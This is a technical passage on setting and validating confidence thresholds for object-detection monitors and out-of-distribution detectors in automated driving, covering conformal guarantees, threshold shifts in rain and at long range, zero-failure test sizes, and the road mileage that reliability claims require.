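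The guarantee depends on the frames being independent random draws from one distribution. If they come from clear days, it covers clear days with the same mix of distances, places and traffic. Adding rainy frames doesn't solve this. If 90 percent of frames are clear with a wrong share of 0.5 percent, and 10 percent are rainy with a wrong share of 5 percent, the average is 0.95 percent. The threshold meets a 1 percent limit overall, but the wrong share in rain is five times that limit.

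### Testing the same threshold in new conditions

Patel and Jung therefore select a threshold in one condition, use it unchanged in another, and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there. They classify the limit as "applicable" in the new condition if the whole interval is at or below it, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" otherwise. With a limit of 10 percent, for example, the result is "applicable" for an interval from 4 to 8 percent, "not applicable" for 12 to 20 percent, and "not determined" for 6 to 15 percent. If the data meet the assumptions, the probability of a wrong "applicable" or "not applicable" result is at most 2.5 percent for each test.

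They tested shifts between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two datasets, in both directions. They set target error limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent in advance, plus looser limits of 5 and 10 percent for exploration.

The table shows four moves after which the limit did not apply in at least some tests. The shares of wrong detections are measured before the monitor rejects anything.

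| Move | Score | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC here measures how well the score separates wrong detections from correct ones. It was slightly higher in rain than in clear weather. But with a threshold selected for the 10 percent limit, the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17 in rain, an increase that an engineer who checked only AUROC would miss.

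Patel and Jung describe four changes that can push a fixed threshold over its limit:

- The score may separate correct and wrong detections less well.
- Wrong detections may become more common.
- The scores of all detections may shift up or down.
- The wrong detections may be spread differently over the frames.

AUROC shows only the loss of separation. It fell for more distant objects, which was a warning, but wrong detections also became much more common.

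The main change in rain was that a larger share of detections was wrong. Suppose the threshold accepts 60 percent of correct detections and one-sixth of wrong ones in both conditions. Of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts about 40 correct and 5.5 wrong, so 12 percent of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, it accepts about 35 correct and 7 wrong, so 17 percent are wrong. Patel and Jung measured matching percentages when they pooled all accepted detections. The average over frames rose more steeply, from 9 to 17 percent, because the wrong detections were also spread differently across frames.

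Correct detections had a median spatial indicator of 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI, so a threshold selected on nuScenes was too loose for KITTI. It accepted about 25 percent of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8 percent on nuScenes, although AUROC was much higher on KITTI. Because each dataset had its own ensemble, this result is closer to what could happen if a manufacturer retrained a detector and kept the old threshold. It doesn't show what happens when one car moves to another country.

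The rain result is weaker than one might infer from the two AUROC figures. The limit failed to hold in rain only at the 5 or 10 percent targets, never at the 1 percent target. The data contain only 24 rain scenes, and Patel and Jung identified them by the word "rain" in a text description, which doesn't distinguish falling rain from a wet road. The rain scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have caused the change.

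If a limit does not hold in rain, the manufacturer could use a separate threshold for rain, but the vehicle would then need a reliable rain signal. It could also use one threshold strict enough for both dry weather and rain, add checks in the software that runs after the detector, or exclude rain from the operational design domain (ODD).

### Meeting the limit by rejecting most cars

A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero, so a monitor can meet the limit by rejecting nearly every detection. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps.

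The transferred thresholds that met the 1 percent limit kept at most 29 percent of correct detections. Thresholds selected in the new condition did little better, with medians of at most 33 percent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the limit rather than the change of conditions.

The planner would receive an even smaller share of the real cars, because the ensemble missed some before the monitor rejected any. On nuScenes, the ensemble matched 40 percent of the labelled cars. If the monitor then kept 29 percent of those, about 12 percent of the labelled cars would reach the planner. Patel and Jung trained these networks for about half the usual time, so a production detector would probably find more cars.

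A missed car can be more dangerous than a false one, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, show what a guarantee on missed objects can cost. They use the first step of a method by Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, and choose the highest confidence threshold for which

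n/(n + 1) × average share of objects missed + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit,

where n is the number of labelled images. The expected share of missed objects is then within the limit for new images like those used to choose the threshold. This is a weaker promise than the one from Learn then Test, because it holds on average over possible sets of labelled images rather than for 95 percent of them. It needs less data in return. With no misses, 99 images are enough for a 1 percent limit.

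Taylor and colleagues set a 20 percent limit on missed objects for YOLOv8x, a camera-based detector. A single threshold for all weather missed 25 percent of objects in fog, and a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Separate thresholds brought misses within the limit, but at night they produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, 117 per image would be about 4.2 million false alarms an hour.

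They propose letting engineers set the trade-off directly by choosing λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The system then keeps a box when its estimated probability of being a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the threshold is 10 percent. Taylor and colleagues plan to add a guarantee on misses to this rule.

### Guaranteed thresholds for OOD detectors

Similar methods can set thresholds for OOD detectors, but the guarantees usually limit false alarms rather than misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied Learn then Test to ODIN, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. They designed the procedure to reject at most 5 percent of familiar images, with 90 percent confidence. In their test, the detector also flagged more than 99 percent of the ImageNet images, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that rate for other kinds of unfamiliar images.

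*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a method that gives each new input a p-value. The usual formula is

p = (1 + number of familiar inputs with at least as high a score) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of familiar inputs set aside for comparison. If 9 of 999 familiar inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.01. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 1 percent keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 1 percent, provided that ordinary new inputs resemble the stored ones.

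With n familiar images for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A manufacturer that wanted to allow only one false alarm in 36,000 images, or one an hour at ten images a second, would therefore need at least 35,999 familiar images. One hour of video has enough images, but they are far from independent.

Combining detectors weakens the guarantee on the false alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets three detectors to a 5 percent false alarm rate each and accepts an input only if all three accept it. The combined rate could be as high as 15 percent, and the paper says its guarantee does not cover the three detectors together or the detection of every OOD input. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) also sets its threshold by the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. *Everywhere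 Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the share of flags that are false, which is closer to what an engineer needs when OOD inputs are rare.

Guaranteeing a limit on the miss rate requires a representative sample of what the detector should catch. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a fire alarm, which is possible because people can collect pictures of fires. Nobody can draw a random sample of all the unknown objects a car might meet. A manufacturer could collect several hundred unusual obstacles and use them to set the threshold, but the guarantee would cover only similar obstacles.

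### How many error-free tests a limit needs

Even without any errors, a small test can't support a strict limit. Suppose the true error rate is α and the tests are independent. The probability of n tests without an error is (1 − α)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of α or more with an error probability of δ, an engineer needs this to be at most δ, so

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the zero-failure bound. For a 1 percent limit and δ = 5 percent, n must be at least 299. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − α) is close to −α when α is small, the minimum n is about 3/α, an approximation called the rule of three.

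Patel and Jung need 299 independent units to select a threshold for a 1 percent limit and 368 to test it in another condition. The test needs more because it allows an error probability of only 2.5 percent. Both numbers rise if even one accepted detection is wrong. For a limit of 0.1 percent, selection alone requires 2,995 units. None of their conditions had that many frames set aside for selection, so they could not select a threshold for any limit of 0.1 percent or lower.

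The formula applies to independent units, but neighbouring frames are not independent. Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. If 320 error-free frames were independent, they would show that the error rate is below 1 percent. But they could come from eight 20-second scenes, and eight independent units show only that the error rate is below about 31 percent.

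Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that assuming independence despite such clustering can make reliability claims too optimistic, though in some cases they remain conservative.

Patel and Jung tested eight moves between conditions with two scores, three limits and five random divisions of the data, which gave 240 outcomes. When they counted frames as independent, 168 outcomes were either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, only 5 were, all of them "applicable" at the 10 percent limit.

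At the sequence level, the study therefore didn't establish that any limit failed in rain or at long range. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes, but selecting a threshold for the 1 percent limit takes at least 299. Its 24 rain scenes are far fewer than the 368 needed for the test, and the 45 KITTI drives are too few for any of the limits. Scenes cut from one longer drive also share the day, the vehicle and the weather, so even the scene count may overstate the amount of independent data.

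The results for frames are still useful as a warning. Patel and Jung repeated the test with all frames from each sequence on the same side of the split, but still counted individual frames. Every move that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again, so near-identical frames on both sides of the split can't explain these failures. The stated error probability isn't guaranteed, though. The study covers only one network design, one uncertainty measure and one object class, so other detectors could behave differently.

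The same question arises for monitors outside driving. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, sets its threshold from the largest deviation in each complete run rather than from single time steps. Its false alarm level is still approximate because the method omits the correction for a finite number of runs.

### Hours of driving without an error

The rule of three also applies to driving time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle has fewer than one unflagged hazardous error per 10 million hours, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours of driving without such an error. That would take about 34 years with 100 vehicles driving day and night, or about eight years with 10,000 vehicles each driving one hour a day.

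Someone would also have to check that no error occurred. Taylor and colleagues observe that a missed object leaves no record at run time, so a vehicle's own logs may show nothing wrong after a dangerous miss. At ten images a second, 30 million hours contain about a trillion images.

A vehicle that meets the limit could easily fail this test. If its true rate were half the limit, it would average 1.5 errors in 30 million hours and have only a 22 percent chance of making none. After one error, the manufacturer would need about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim.

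*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to whole vehicles. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that an automated vehicle does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 11 million hours at an assumed average speed of 25 miles an hour. Estimating its death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries.

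An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation for an automatic emergency brake that might brake without cause. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) that the calculation's statistical model assumes that events are independent and that their expected number is proportional to the amount of driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that such assumptions may fail when the software or the surroundings change.

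### Ways to lower the burden

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing test driving. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Engineers can count encounters instead of hours. Suppose, as before, that a vehicle meets one unknown obstacle every 1,000 hours. A limit of one hazardous error per 10 million hours then allows one error in 10,000 encounters, and the rule of three requires about 30,000 encounters without an error. A car would need to drive for 30 million hours to meet that many by chance, but engineers can stage them on a test track or collect them from a large fleet. This method works only if engineers know how often such encounters occur and the staged obstacles are as difficult as real ones. It also leaves out errors that occur when there is no unknown obstacle, which need a separate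 argument.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much time such faster testing can save. Software that receives ten inputs a second and must fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights would take 1.14 million years to test in real time. If it received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years. They caution that few real-time systems receive inputs so rarely, and that checking each answer can take longer than running the software.

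Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing much further if their errors were independent. If a camera and a LiDAR system each fail in one encounter in 100, they would both fail in one in 10,000, and engineers could test each with about 300 encounters instead of 30,000. But the same weather can affect both. Suppose one encounter in ten is in fog, each sensor independently fails in a tenth of the foggy encounters, and neither fails outside fog. Each still fails in one encounter in 100, but both fail in one in 1,000, ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent across all encounters.

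*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore models sensor errors together with weather and the movement of other traffic, instead of treating them like random hardware failures. Butler and Finelli raise a related objection to redundant software, arguing that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates, because testing the combined system directly would take too long.

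A manufacturer can also use evidence from before the road tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start with the engineers' confidence that the vehicle meets a much stricter goal and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it. With 90 percent prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, the 275 million test miles fall to 69 million. With only 10 percent, they rise to 476 million. The same calculation for a limit of one error per 10 million hours gives about 7.5 million hours at 90 percent confidence and 52 million at 10 percent.

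The saving depends on whether that prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such confidence would be harder to justify for a trained perception model, whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is the main uncertainty.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also states that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Zhao and colleagues consider engineers who release a new version after driving 69 million miles without a death. They calculate that the engineers need about 19 million more miles if they are 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, but about 170 million more if they are only 80 percent confident, which is over twice the distance driven with the old version.
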